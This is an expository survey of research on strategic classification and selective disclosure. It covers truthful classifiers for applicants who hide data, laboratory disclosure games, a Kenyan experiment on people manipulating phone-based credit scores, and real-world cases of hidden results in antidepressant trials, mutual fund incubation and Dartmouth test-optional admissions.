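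With no gaps in the training data, the method rejects any incomplete record, so applicants gain nothing by hiding values. With 10% of values missing, it has to accept some incomplete records, which strategic applicants exploit. As gaps become more common, the method has more examples of each combination of missing values to learn from, and strategic applicants do less damage. For a principal who uses hill-climbing, missing data reduce accuracy more than strategic behavior does. At 20% missing, the gaps lower the best accuracy with honest applicants by 5.3 percentage points, from 86.1% to 80.8%, and protecting against strategic applicants lowers accuracy by another 1.6 points.

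Imputation loses only half a point on the Australian data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the values it filled in happened to count against applicants, so few gained by leaving a field blank. They give the same explanation for Poland, where imputation matches hill-climbing under strategic reporting. The explanation fits less well there, since imputation loses more than five points.

This protection is accidental. On the German data, imputation's strategic accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs, compared with 2.9 for hill-climbing. On the Australian data, its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 70.1% when the classifier used all 15 fields, because more fields give applicants more chances to find a favourable default. A principal could instead choose the defaults deliberately. *Predictive Analytics with Strategically Missing Data* does this for regression, where the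 principal predicts a number, by deriving defaults that give people a reason to disclose.

### Using every field

The next table shows the classifiers' results using all the fields, with numerical values divided into ranges. The hill-climbing results are for the version that combines 60 sets of one or two fields each.

| Method, all fields | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
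| Truthful logistic regression | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| Hill-climbing | 78.2% | 62.0% | 72.4% | 64.4% |
| MINCUT | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Imputation | 80.9% → 72.3% | 65.9% → 55.4% | 78.3% → 50.3% | 69.7% → 50.1% |

When applicants withhold data, ordinary logistic regression with imputation does no better than chance on the Polish dataset. The truthful version scores one point below what the ordinary version achieves with honest applicants, and this gap is at most three points on the other datasets. So in this test, a principal loses little performance by removing the incentive to hide data, provided it uses the right truthful method.

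The wrong classifier can be useless. MINCUT rejects applicants whose records are unlike any in training. When it uses all the fields, almost every new record is unlike those in training, so its accuracy is close to 50% on every dataset. It has the same problem with only four fields on the Polish data, where all four are continuous numbers. Dividing them into ranges raises its accuracy from 50.1% to 69.2%. Truthful logistic regression gets only 49.9% on the Taiwanese data with four fields, but reaches 64.6% with ranges and 67.1% with inverted fields.

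All these accuracies depend on having equal numbers of good and bad risks, which a real lender rarely has. Only 410 of the 5,910 Polish records belong to the smaller class, so a classifier that accepts everyone is right 93.1% of the time. On the unbalanced data, the standard methods tend to accept everyone when applicants are strategic, so their high accuracy is misleading.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranks a randomly chosen good risk above a randomly chosen bad one. On the unbalanced Polish data, with four fields and 20% of values missing, strategic reporting lowers this figure from 77% to 66% for imputation. The figure stays at 76% for truthful logistic regression with ranges.

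### How many records the principal needs to learn from

*Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021), a companion paper, explains much of MINCUT's failure. It analyzes how many past records a principal needs to choose a rule almost as good as the best available. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate is within η of the best.

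Ordinary learning can fail no matter how many records are available. Suppose half of all applicants are unqualified and have record A, and the other half are qualified and have record B. An applicant with A can pass as B, and one with B can pass as C, but one with A can't pass as C. A principal who learns from honest records will accept B and reject A. Every unqualified applicant will then show B, and the principal will be wrong half the time. Accepting only C would give no errors, but the training data contain no C, so the principal can find this rule only by considering what applicants can turn their records into.

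The remedy is to judge each possible rule by the errors it would make after every applicant in the training data had responded to it. Zhang and Conitzer prove that this needs on the order of

(D + ln(1/δ))/η²

records, and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in general. D is the *VC dimension* of the rules after applicants respond, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of records that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

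In ordinary learning, a principal who allows every conceivable rule can learn nothing useful about records it hasn't seen. Zhang and Conitzer show that such learning can become possible when applicants are strategic. If any two possible changes made in sequence also count as a possible change, as with hiding, D is at most the width of the order. That width also affects how long a record the principal needs against unknown impostors.

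Suppose a charity wants to serve people with low savings, and customers can understate their savings but not overstate them. The width is 1, because of any two balances the larger can pass as the smaller. Whatever rule the charity announces, its effect is to accept everyone above some threshold, and a threshold is easy to learn. (It is also a poor rule for this charity, since anyone rich enough to qualify for nothing can still pass as poor.)

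The width is much larger when applicants can hide fields. With four yes/no fields, the width is 32, because there are 32 records with exactly three fields filled in and hiding fields cannot turn one of them into another. With 20 such fields, it is about 635 million. MINCUT searches over every truthful rule, so in the worst case it needs a number of records proportional to the width, and it was trained on only 300 German records.

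The other two truthful methods consider far fewer rules. For hill-climbing, Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that the error rates in training and on new applicants differ by at most about √(dn/m), ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the VC dimension of the simpler classifiers, n is the number of those classifiers and m is the number of training records. The bound grows with d and n, which is a good reason to combine a few simple classifiers rather than one for every set of fields.

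### Simulated hiding and honest training data

The credit records are real, but a program simulated the withholding by computing each applicant's best response to a classifier she was assumed to know perfectly. Real applicants may not know the rule or may misjudge it, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues note that this could make the standard methods more or less accurate than in the test. Truthful classifiers are less exposed to this problem because showing everything is already an applicant's best response.

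The honest gaps were also artificial, created by deleting values at random. Such gaps are unrelated to creditworthiness, whereas a recent immigrant may have no credit history for reasons that also affect her income. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt groups with more missing data. They regard this as partly unavoidable, because if a classifier accepted applications with every field blank, anyone could get accepted by withholding everything.

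Ordinary classifiers can also penalize people for leaving a field blank. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) simulates one optional field and compares a model that uses it with a model that leaves it out. Using the field reduced the chance of a positive outcome by up to 18% for people who had not shared it. For a principal, protecting people's freedom not to answer is therefore a different aim from removing the incentive to hide.

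The assumption of honest training data is harder to satisfy. Suppose the college in the SAT and ACT example used to look only at the ACT, so that applicants with an ACT score sent nothing else. In its past records, 60% of applicants with only a high ACT score would be qualified, as would 60% of those with only a high SAT score. The college would accept both groups, and new applicants with one high and one low score would hide the low one. It would be wrong 30% of the time instead of 27.5%, even though it had used a truthful classifier. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call training on strategic data the immediate open question.

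Later work has addressed it mainly in theory. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of missing knowledge separately. In one setting, the principal sees only records that agents have already changed. In the other, the principal does not know which changes agents can make, and the paper gives nearly tight bounds on learning for several versions of this setting. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) drops the assumption that agents know the classifier exactly. It still computes agents' best responses, and shows how to do so efficiently under three kinds of uncertainty.

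Some lenders' records include applicants' actual choices about what to share. Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* studies loan applicants at a leading German online lender who could decide whether to share their payment data. Applicants with lower credit scores were more likely to share. This is consistent with the model, because the lender already sees the score, and an applicant with a low one may need other evidence in her favour. Sharing was associated with more approvals, lower interest rates and fewer later defaults, as we would expect if applicants with reassuring payment data were the most willing to share it. But the lender never sees the data that applicants withhold, so we cannot tell from such records how many good or bad risks a truthful classifier would have sorted correctly.

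## Experiments with people who disclose, evaluate and manipulate

In the tests on credit records, a program worked out which fields each applicant should hide. Experiments replace the program with people, who may fail to find the best strategy or refuse to use it. Laboratory experiments also put people in the principal's place. These principals don't announce a policy. They guess an agent's type after seeing what he has shown them, so the experiments test whether evaluators allow for hiding and selection when they rely on their own judgement. In a field experiment in Kenya, the principal was a computed rule, and more than 1,500 people had the chance to earn money by scoring well under it.

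### Why silence should give an agent away

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each published an argument that a principal need not worry much about agents who can only hide information. Suppose an agent has a grade from 1 to 5, with all five equally likely. He can show the grade or stay silent, but he can't fake it, and the principal knows he has one. She wants to guess the grade correctly, and he wants her guess to be as high as possible.

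1. If every agent stayed silent, the principal would guess the average, 3. An agent with a 5 does better by showing it.
2. Silence now comes only from agents with grades 1 to 4, so the principal guesses 2.5. An agent with a 4 does better by showing it.
3. That leaves grades 1 to 3 and a guess of 2, so an agent with a 3 shows his grade.
4. That leaves grades 1 and 2 and a guess of 1.5, so an agent with a 2 shows his grade.
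5. Only agents with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, so silence means a 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It works only if principals draw the right conclusion from silence and agents expect them to. Suppose 60% of principals infer nothing from silence and guess 3, while the other 40% know which grades agents hide. If agents with a 1 or a 2 hide their grades, the second group guesses 1.5, and the average guess after silence is 2.4. An agent with a 2 then does better by hiding his grade, and an agent with a 3 does better by showing it. Unravelling stops partway because some principals are naive, even though every agent behaves rationally.

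### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that agents in a simple disclosure game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much an agent withheld depended strongly on how he expected principals to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average.

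The principals did worse than the agents. Many were not sceptical enough about silence because they misjudged which agents stay silent. This was not mere carelessness, since their guesses matched their stated beliefs. Jin and colleagues limit this finding to principals who did not receive repeated feedback. Many real evaluators also lack such feedback, since a lender or a college rarely finds out what an applicant left out.

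Agents don't always predict principals so well. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, agents who could disclose two attributes revealed more unfavourable information than agents who could disclose only one. They expected principals to be more suspicious of a missing attribute, particularly if they disclosed just the other one. But principals were no more suspicious than when agents could disclose only one attribute, so these agents had overestimated the principals' reasoning.

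Evaluators can also be too suspicious. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* studied managers who could base decisions on a market that predicts future events. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information in its prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating. Perhaps people overrate a threat they have been thinking about, even though they overlook missing evidence.

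### Choosing one ball out of fifty

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) let agents choose which results to show. They recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University and assigned each to play either an agent or a principal for 30 rounds, with a new partner every round.

Each round begins with an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls have the letter A, 25% have B, 20% have C and 10% have D. In a yellow urn, the percentages are 10% A, 20% B, 25% C and 45% D. The agent sees the urn's colour and the letters on T balls drawn from it, and he may show the principal up to m of them. The principal then guesses the percentage chance that the urn is red. The agent earns that number of points whatever the colour, while the principal's chance of winning 100 points rises with the accuracy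 of her guess. An agent with a red urn corresponds to the capable type, and one with a yellow urn to the impostor.

The six versions of the game differed only in T and m, which everyone knew. Agents could show one ball in half of the versions and three in the other half, and they had either exactly that many balls, 10 or 50.

In theory, the agent shows his best balls, so an A is weaker evidence of a red urn as T increases. If the A was his only ball, the urn is red with probability 82%. If he picked it from ten balls, the probability is 60%, because 65% of agents with yellow urns also have an A to show. If he picked it from 50, the probability is barely above 50%, because almost every agent has an A, whichever urn he has.

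### How far agents selected

Farina and colleagues measured selection by scoring the letters from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and counted a missing ball as a D. An agent who showed balls at random would average 2.5. The figures in the table come from the last 15 rounds, when players had some experience.

| Balls the agent could show | Share of these he showed | Average grade | Average grade if agents always showed their best |
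|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 |

Agents who could not choose which balls to show often hid what they had, as in earlier experiments on silence. Hiding almost disappeared when agents had more balls than they could show, because they could then find good ones. In the last 15 rounds, 24% of the agents followed the theoretical strategy every time, and 56% followed it in at least 80% of the rounds.

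The average grades were still lower than predicted in every version of the game, partly because of a minority of agents whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse. With a red urn, these agents showed their best balls like everyone else. With a yellow urn, they held back their good balls and often showed their worst. They made up 9% of agents in the game with three balls out of ten, 17% with three out of 50, and 18% with a single ball. They could not have lied, since every ball was genuine, but they apparently did not want to mislead the principal with an unrepresentative result.

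The theory of separating sets assumes that all impostors imitate the capable type as closely as they can. If a few refuse, it can make a large difference. Suppose 17% of agents with yellow urns show something other than three As, and all other agents always show three As. Three As would then come from a red urn with probability 1/(1 + 0.83), or about 55%, which is still weak evidence. But a principal who sees anything else can be sure that the urn is yellow. The correlation between the colour of the urn and the best possible guess would be about 0.3, compared with zero if nobody refused.

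The correlations in the experiment follow this pattern. A correlation of 1 means the principal always knows the colour, and 0 means she learns nothing.

| Balls the agent could show | Theory | Best use of what agents showed | Principals' actual guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
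| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With 50 balls to choose from, agents revealed much more than the theory predicts. Researchers have often found the same in experiments on "cheap talk", where agents can claim anything without proof. Cai and Wang (2006) attribute this extra disclosure to a dislike of lying.

In the fifth row, selection helps the principal, as is sometimes possible in theory. Three balls chosen from ten are better evidence than three balls with no choice, because an agent with a yellow urn often can't find three good ones. What agents showed became more informative, with the correlation rising from 0.73 to 0.82, although whether this change is statistically significant depends on the test. The principals' guesses hardly improved.

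### How far principals discounted

When an A was the agent's only ball, principals put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which matches the contents of the urns. When the agent had picked the A from 50 balls, they put it at 64%. So they understood that a chosen A is weaker evidence, but they didn't lower their guesses enough.

Farina and colleagues estimated how much lower principals' guesses were when agents could choose their balls, holding the average grade of the evidence fixed. They compared this discount with the correct discount given how agents actually behaved.

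| Balls shown | Chosen from | Principals' discount (points) | Correct discount (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 50 | 28 | 43 |

Principals therefore made about two-thirds to four-fifths of the necessary adjustment. Overall, their guesses were 5 to 12 points too high, depending on the version of the game.

In the same data, principals' errors were of similar size after silence and after selection. When agents could not choose among their balls and showed all they had, principals' guesses were 5 points too high for one ball and 3 points too low for three. When these agents showed nothing, the guesses were 10 and 15 points too high. When agents selected which balls to show, the guesses were 5 to 12 points too high. Selection caused more error overall because it affected nearly every message when agents had many balls, while principals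 encountered hidden evidence only about a third of the time when agents had no choice.

Farina and colleagues can explain these patterns by supposing that a fixed share of principals take evidence at face value and read nothing into silence. A rough calculation from their regression gives a share of about a third. The right guess after an A chosen from 50 balls was about 55. If naive principals guess 82 and the others guess 55, one in three must be naive for the average to be 64. But the average would be the same if every principal made two-thirds of the right adjustment. The remedy might then be different, because a committee vote could overcome the error of a naive minority but not one that every member makes.

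An average also doesn't show whether principals make mistakes because they misjudge people or because they misjudge probabilities. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), some decision-makers faced a robot persuader instead of a human one. If a principal knows how a robot chooses its evidence, any remaining mistake can't come from misreading the persuader's motives.

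These errors are a reason to fix a policy in advance. A principal who had worked out the right guess for each possible message before the session would not have been swayed by a row of As. But she would have needed a good idea of how agents behave. If she had assumed that they all select as heavily as the theory predicts, she would have given too little weight to the evidence from agents with 50 balls.

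### Requiring agents to show more

Regulators often respond to hidden evidence by requiring disclosure. When agents can choose from many balls, requiring them to show m of them changes almost nothing, because they already show that many.

Farina and colleagues expect compulsory disclosure to have only a small effect when agents have one ball. They simulated the one-ball game with the strategies they had observed. With voluntary disclosure, the correlation between the principal's guess and the colour of the urn was 0.32. Under compulsory disclosure, it stayed at 0.32 if principals responded to each message as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average guesses became correct. The benefit is small because the rule also stops deception-averse agents from hiding a good ball drawn from a yellow urn, and their hiding it gave principals useful information.

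Another remedy is to ask for more evidence. In theory, raising m always helps the principal if T stays the same. When agents had ten balls to choose from, principals learned far more from three balls than from one, and the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.62. When agents had 50, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15. That fall isn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that asking for three results helped in this case.

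### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Some lenders in developing countries offer loans through a phone app and calculate credit scores from applicants' phone use. Unlike the agents in the urn games, who could only choose among results, these borrowers can change the behaviour that the lender measures, and they learn which habits raise their borrowing limits. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that imitates such a lender and tested it with 1,557 people in Kenya.

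The participants were adults with smartphones who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Every week, the app offered each of them a randomly assigned challenge. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes three kinds. In a control week, participants received 50 shillings just for accepting, so the app recorded their normal behaviour. A simple challenge paid them for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent after 6 p.m. A complex challenge paid them up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, say, high earners, whether or not they were.

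The simple challenges measured the cost of faking each behaviour. The researchers varied the rate of pay at random, sometimes charging participants for a behaviour instead of rewarding it, and compared the paid weeks with the control weeks. Their model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, so doubling the rate of pay doubles the response. If c is the estimated cost, a payment of b cents per action leads a typical participant to add about b/c actions a week.

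| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Actions added per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with someone not in one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

People can send more texts cheaply and easily, but calls cost more, and receiving one requires someone else to call. Björkegren and colleagues also found that people have more trouble changing complicated measures, such as how much the length of their calls varies, than simple ones, such as the average length.

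A lender that knows these costs can allow for manipulation when it chooses its rule. If everyone added 29 texts, the lender could subtract 29 from each person's count and recover the original totals. But a uniform correction fails when some people find manipulation easier than others. Suppose a rule pays 1 cent per text, and faking texts costs one participant half as much as another. The first adds 57 texts and the second adds 29, a difference that has nothing to do with their incomes. If the rule pays for calls instead, the same two people add about four and two. Calls may therefore be the better measure even if texts predict income more accurately when nobody manipulates.

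The manipulation-aware method of Björkegren and colleagues makes this trade-off automatically. An ordinary method fits its rule to people's normal behaviour, while theirs accounts for how people will respond to the rule. Incentive-aware learning does this too, but it takes the possible changes as given, whereas in this method the principal measures how hard each change is for people.

### Secret and published rules

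The researchers tested both methods in the complex challenges. Some participants learned only which trait the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the rule in plain language, such as a base payment of 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, plus 5 for every ten calls made. They could also move sliders to see how much different habits would earn them.

In the 2020 results, publishing the rule reduced the predictive performance of the ordinary methods by 23% on average, but reduced that of the manipulation-aware method by only about 8%.

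Accounting for manipulation need not make a rule much less accurate when the rule stays secret. The 2026 version of the model predicts that if participants didn't know the rules, the typical error in guessing income would be $3.57 for the ordinary rule and $3.58 for the manipulation-aware rule. If the researchers published the rules, the errors would be $3.88 and $3.59. For the rule that guesses intelligence, the model predicts that publication would have almost no effect with either method. A principal might therefore want to check whether a rule leads to much manipulation before designing a new one.

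Measuring costs this way means paying people for months to change their habits. Björkegren and colleagues also asked people what they would do in hypothetical situations. Based on the answers, faking calls was only about 1.4 times as costly as faking texts, while the experiment found it was nearly 14 times as costly. Even so, the model predicts that a published income rule based on these answers would have an error of $3.64 and achieve about four-fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs.

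The comparison between secret and published rules may make secrecy look more effective than it is. The researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge after a published rule for the same trait, so participants couldn't carry over what they had learned. A real lender's customers can share what they learn for years. But few real applicants get sliders. In focus groups, people struggled even with decimals, and the researchers had to restate 0.3 shillings per text as 3 shillings per ten texts. The analysis also leaves out any week in which a participant didn't accept the challenge or upload data, and the people who dropped out may have been the least interested in manipulating.

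### Higher stakes, longer records and uncertain types

Agents with red urns mostly showed the best evidence they had, as the theory assumes. But to do this, the students only needed to know that an A is better than a B, while the applied researcher has to know which conference the committee counts.

Agents with yellow urns departed from the theory more often, and higher stakes might change that. In the game with three balls out of ten, deception-averse agents earned 28 points less per round than those who followed the theory, or about 34 cents at the experiment's exchange rate. Over the session, the difference was about $10. With three balls out of 50, it was about $5. The same share of people might not give up a job or a loan to avoid misleading a principal.

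The effect of experience is harder to predict. After every round, Farina and colleagues told both players the urn's colour and showed them all the balls the agent could have chosen. In many versions of the game, agents became more selective during the session and principals became more sceptical. A longer game might therefore have had fewer honest impostors and fewer naive principals. Hiring committees have years to learn, but they don't see the papers that candidates leave out.

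The experiment also gave both sides knowledge that they rarely have in practice. Agents knew their own types for certain, and principals knew what each urn contained and how many balls the agent had drawn. Farina and colleagues fixed these beliefs so that any mistakes would come from how principals reason about selection, not from wrong beliefs about T.

None of these experiments had a human principal announce a cut-off and an agent build a long record to meet it, so they don't test the sample sizes in the 2019 theorems. None of them added a requirement unrelated to quality, such as a mark found on only a few balls. In theory, such a requirement would make an A chosen from 50 balls much better evidence.

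## Records of evaluation systems in use

Doctors, investors and admissions officers, unlike the students in the urn experiment, rarely see what an agent left out. But in a few cases the missing results survived in a regulator's files, a database of fund returns, a college's computer system or the traffic of a public website. Researchers could then compare all of the agents' results with the ones they showed, in settings where sales, savings and careers depended on the outcome.

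### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was meant to measure. Medical journals lack this protection because they receive only the papers that someone chose to write and submit.

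In 2008, a group led by Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about those trials. The counts below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive instead | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

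A doctor who read every published paper would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA saw them in 38 of 74 trials, or 51%. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs did work better than a placebo, but the published average overstated their benefit by about a third.

In the terms of the 2019 model, the companies or their authors hid 22 bad results and converted 11 into good ones. Conversion alone could mislead readers. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that journals published the results of every trial of fluoxetine and of controlled-release paroxetine, but the FDA's data gave effects 10% and 11% smaller, respectively, than the published ones. Checking only for missing trials would not have revealed this difference.

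Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022).

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials published as negative | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
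| Average effect in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

(The follow-up apparently reclassified one older trial, which is why it has 4 of 37 where the earlier count gives 3 of 36.)

The newer drugs varied widely around this average. Journals reported all the trials of the two newest drugs accurately, including the negative ones. Vilazodone had seven trials, two positive and five negative, and journals published only the two positive ones. If a useless drug had a 1 in 40 chance of beating a placebo in any one trial, it would succeed in two trials out of two about once in 1,600 attempts, but in at least two out of seven about once in 83. The full record is still evidence for the drug, but chance alone is about 19 times as likely to produce at least two successes in seven trials as two in two.

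### Whether trial registration worked

Several rules changed between the two groups of drugs. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004, a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months of the following year. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

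Turner and colleagues list the registry number of each newer trial, if it has one. Sorting their 15 negative trials by this number gives a striking pattern:

| Negative trials of newer drugs | Published as negative | Published only in a positive pooled paper | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without a registry number | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every trial with a registry number was published. This fits Gao's result that an evaluator who knows how much data an agent has can treat any missing data as bad news. But the comparison is small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug. The unregistered trials may also date from an earlier time, when companies felt less pressure to publish.

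Registration did not prevent negative trials from being reported as positive. One paper combined two registered trials of desvenlafaxine, both negative, and reported a positive result. The pooled effect on the original measure was 0.10, well within the range of chance, but the result became significant when the paper used a different method for patients who had dropped out. The paper gave the separate trials' negative results on the fifth page of its results section.

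Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway. Enforcement has been weak. By the time of their paper, companies and other sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in uncollected fines. The size of the improvement also depends on which doses count. If the analysis includes only doses the FDA unambiguously approved, the journals and the FDA's files both give 0.33 for the newer drugs. That comparison leaves out many of the weaker results, which a company would have most reason to hide.

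A stronger remedy is Registered Reports, a model in which reviewers judge a study's question and method, and the journal commits to a decision on publication before the researchers collect data. More than 300 journals in various fields offered this by late 2021, but major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

### Funds that begin in private

An investment company can create a good track record through *incubation*, which means starting several funds and showing the public only some of them. Gibson and Finke (2014) explain that the company registers each fund with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, but does not advertise it until the returns are known. It then often closes the unsuccessful funds without publicizing them.

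Luck alone can make the surviving funds look skilful. Suppose a company starts 12 equally good funds, and chance makes their average annual returns over the trial period vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the returns are normally distributed, the best of the 12 will on average beat the funds' shared true return by 1.63 standard deviations, or nearly 5 points a year. An investor who sees only that fund has no way to know about the other 11.

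Darden, the business school where the finance scholar Richard Evans works, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds and heavily advertised one that had returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its performance afterward was mediocre.

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans 2010) measured the effect across the industry. Funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and they attracted more money than other funds when they opened to the public. The advantage then disappeared, so the record that investors had relied on did not predict future returns.

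Selection may not explain the whole reversal. *Star Creation* points out that some companies subsidize their incubated funds and end the subsidy when the funds open to the public. A fund could then do worse after opening even if the company had opened every fund it started. Investors lose either way, but a full list of funds would reveal only the selection, and they would need the accounts to detect the subsidy.

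*Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) found that fund companies were more likely to open incubated funds with high total returns, but that risk-adjusted returns made no difference. When companies in the same industry decided which managers to promote, they went by risk-adjusted returns instead. So companies seem to have used the better measure of skill to promote managers, but not to choose which funds to sell.

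Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, report that many of the funds that companies opened to the public had underperformed during incubation. These funds tended to have investment objectives that attract a lot of money. A company that wants fees will sometimes sell a fashionable fund with a poor record, whereas agents in the theory of selective disclosure always show their best results.

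*Star Creation* calls incubation misleading and argues that the SEC must deal with it better. Investors and researchers can protect themselves without waiting for a new rule. Evans shows that screening out returns by the fund's age or by the date it received its ticker symbol removes the bias, but ignoring small funds does not. A ticker is the short code investors use to look up a fund, so returns from before that date mostly belong to the private period. This policy is easy to apply because the principal doesn't need to know how many funds failed. Its drawback is that a good fund has to start its record again when it opens to the public.

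### Test scores that applicants withheld

Drug companies and fund companies mostly hid results that would have hurt them, but many applicants to Dartmouth College hid results that would probably have helped them.

Dartmouth stopped requiring SAT or ACT scores during the Covid pandemic. In early 2024, at the request of its president and its dean of admissions, four of its professors reported on what test scores contributed to admissions (*Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*). The college gave them anonymized records that linked applications to later grades. Three of the four then wrote a longer analysis, *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025).

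One study of a college's admissions covered two years in which test scores were compulsory and two in which they were optional. In the optional years, 46% of applicants, about 26,000 people, asked the college not to use their scores. Many of them had already had their scores sent to the college when they took the test. The admissions officers did not use these scores, but the researchers could later see about 5,000 of them.

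Applicants tended to hide low scores. The average reported score rose from 1421 out of 1600 when reporting was compulsory to 1465 when it was optional. If applicants as a whole were no better than before, those who hid their scores must have averaged about 1370. An outsider who looked only at reported scores would have thought the applicant pool had improved.

Applicants misjudged which scores were worth reporting. Whatever their background, about 40% of those with a score of 1400 reported it, as did about 60% of those with 1450. But the college judges scores in context, and a 1400 from a small rural school where few students reach 1200 impresses it much more than a 1400 from a typical applicant. The table compares applicants who had similar scores but made different choices in the years when reporting scores was optional. "Less advantaged" applicants are those whose parents didn't go to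 college, who attended a high school among the most disadvantaged fifth in America, or who lived in a neighbourhood with a below-average income.

| Applicants | Score | Admitted if they reported it | Admitted if they withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged | 1420 or more | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| First in family to attend college | 1420 or more | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Less advantaged | 1450–1490 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
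| First in family to attend college | 1450–1490 | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Not first in family | 1450–1490 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

If reporting caused the whole difference in the first row, about 7 in every 100 less advantaged applicants who hid a score of 1420 or more lost a place by hiding it. The principal's error here was false rejection. Applicants with lower scores probably gained, since they did slightly better by hiding them, and perhaps so did some advantaged applicants who filled the remaining places.

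Sacerdote and colleagues don't blame the applicants. Anyone could look up that Dartmouth students had a median score of 1520 and that a quarter scored below 1440, so a student with 1400 would reasonably conclude that her score was a weakness. She could not have known how the college adjusted for her school, because it had never explained this. She was in the same position as an applied researcher who doesn't know that the committee counts KDD papers.

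The estimates involve some guesswork because only 19% of the hidden scores were visible, and Sacerdote and colleagues weight these to represent the rest. They assume that scores had the same distribution in the compulsory and optional years, although the number of applicants rose by 35% and the share from abroad rose from 17% to 24%. They report similar results under two other assumptions. A harder problem is that applicants who reported a score may have differed in other ways from those who hid the same score, such as having better advice about the rest of the application. Results from the compulsory years give some independent support, because less advantaged applicants with scores from 1400 to 1440 had an 8.0% chance of admission then, compared with 3.8% for others.

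Applicants to other colleges appear more skilful at deciding whether to disclose their scores. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) examined applications to 50 major American colleges for entry in autumn 2021. Applicants withheld low scores and disclosed high ones, and they adjusted their choices to each college's selectivity, its published statements about tests and the strength of their own grades. These findings are compatible with the mistakes applicants made at Dartmouth, which concerned something the college had not published.

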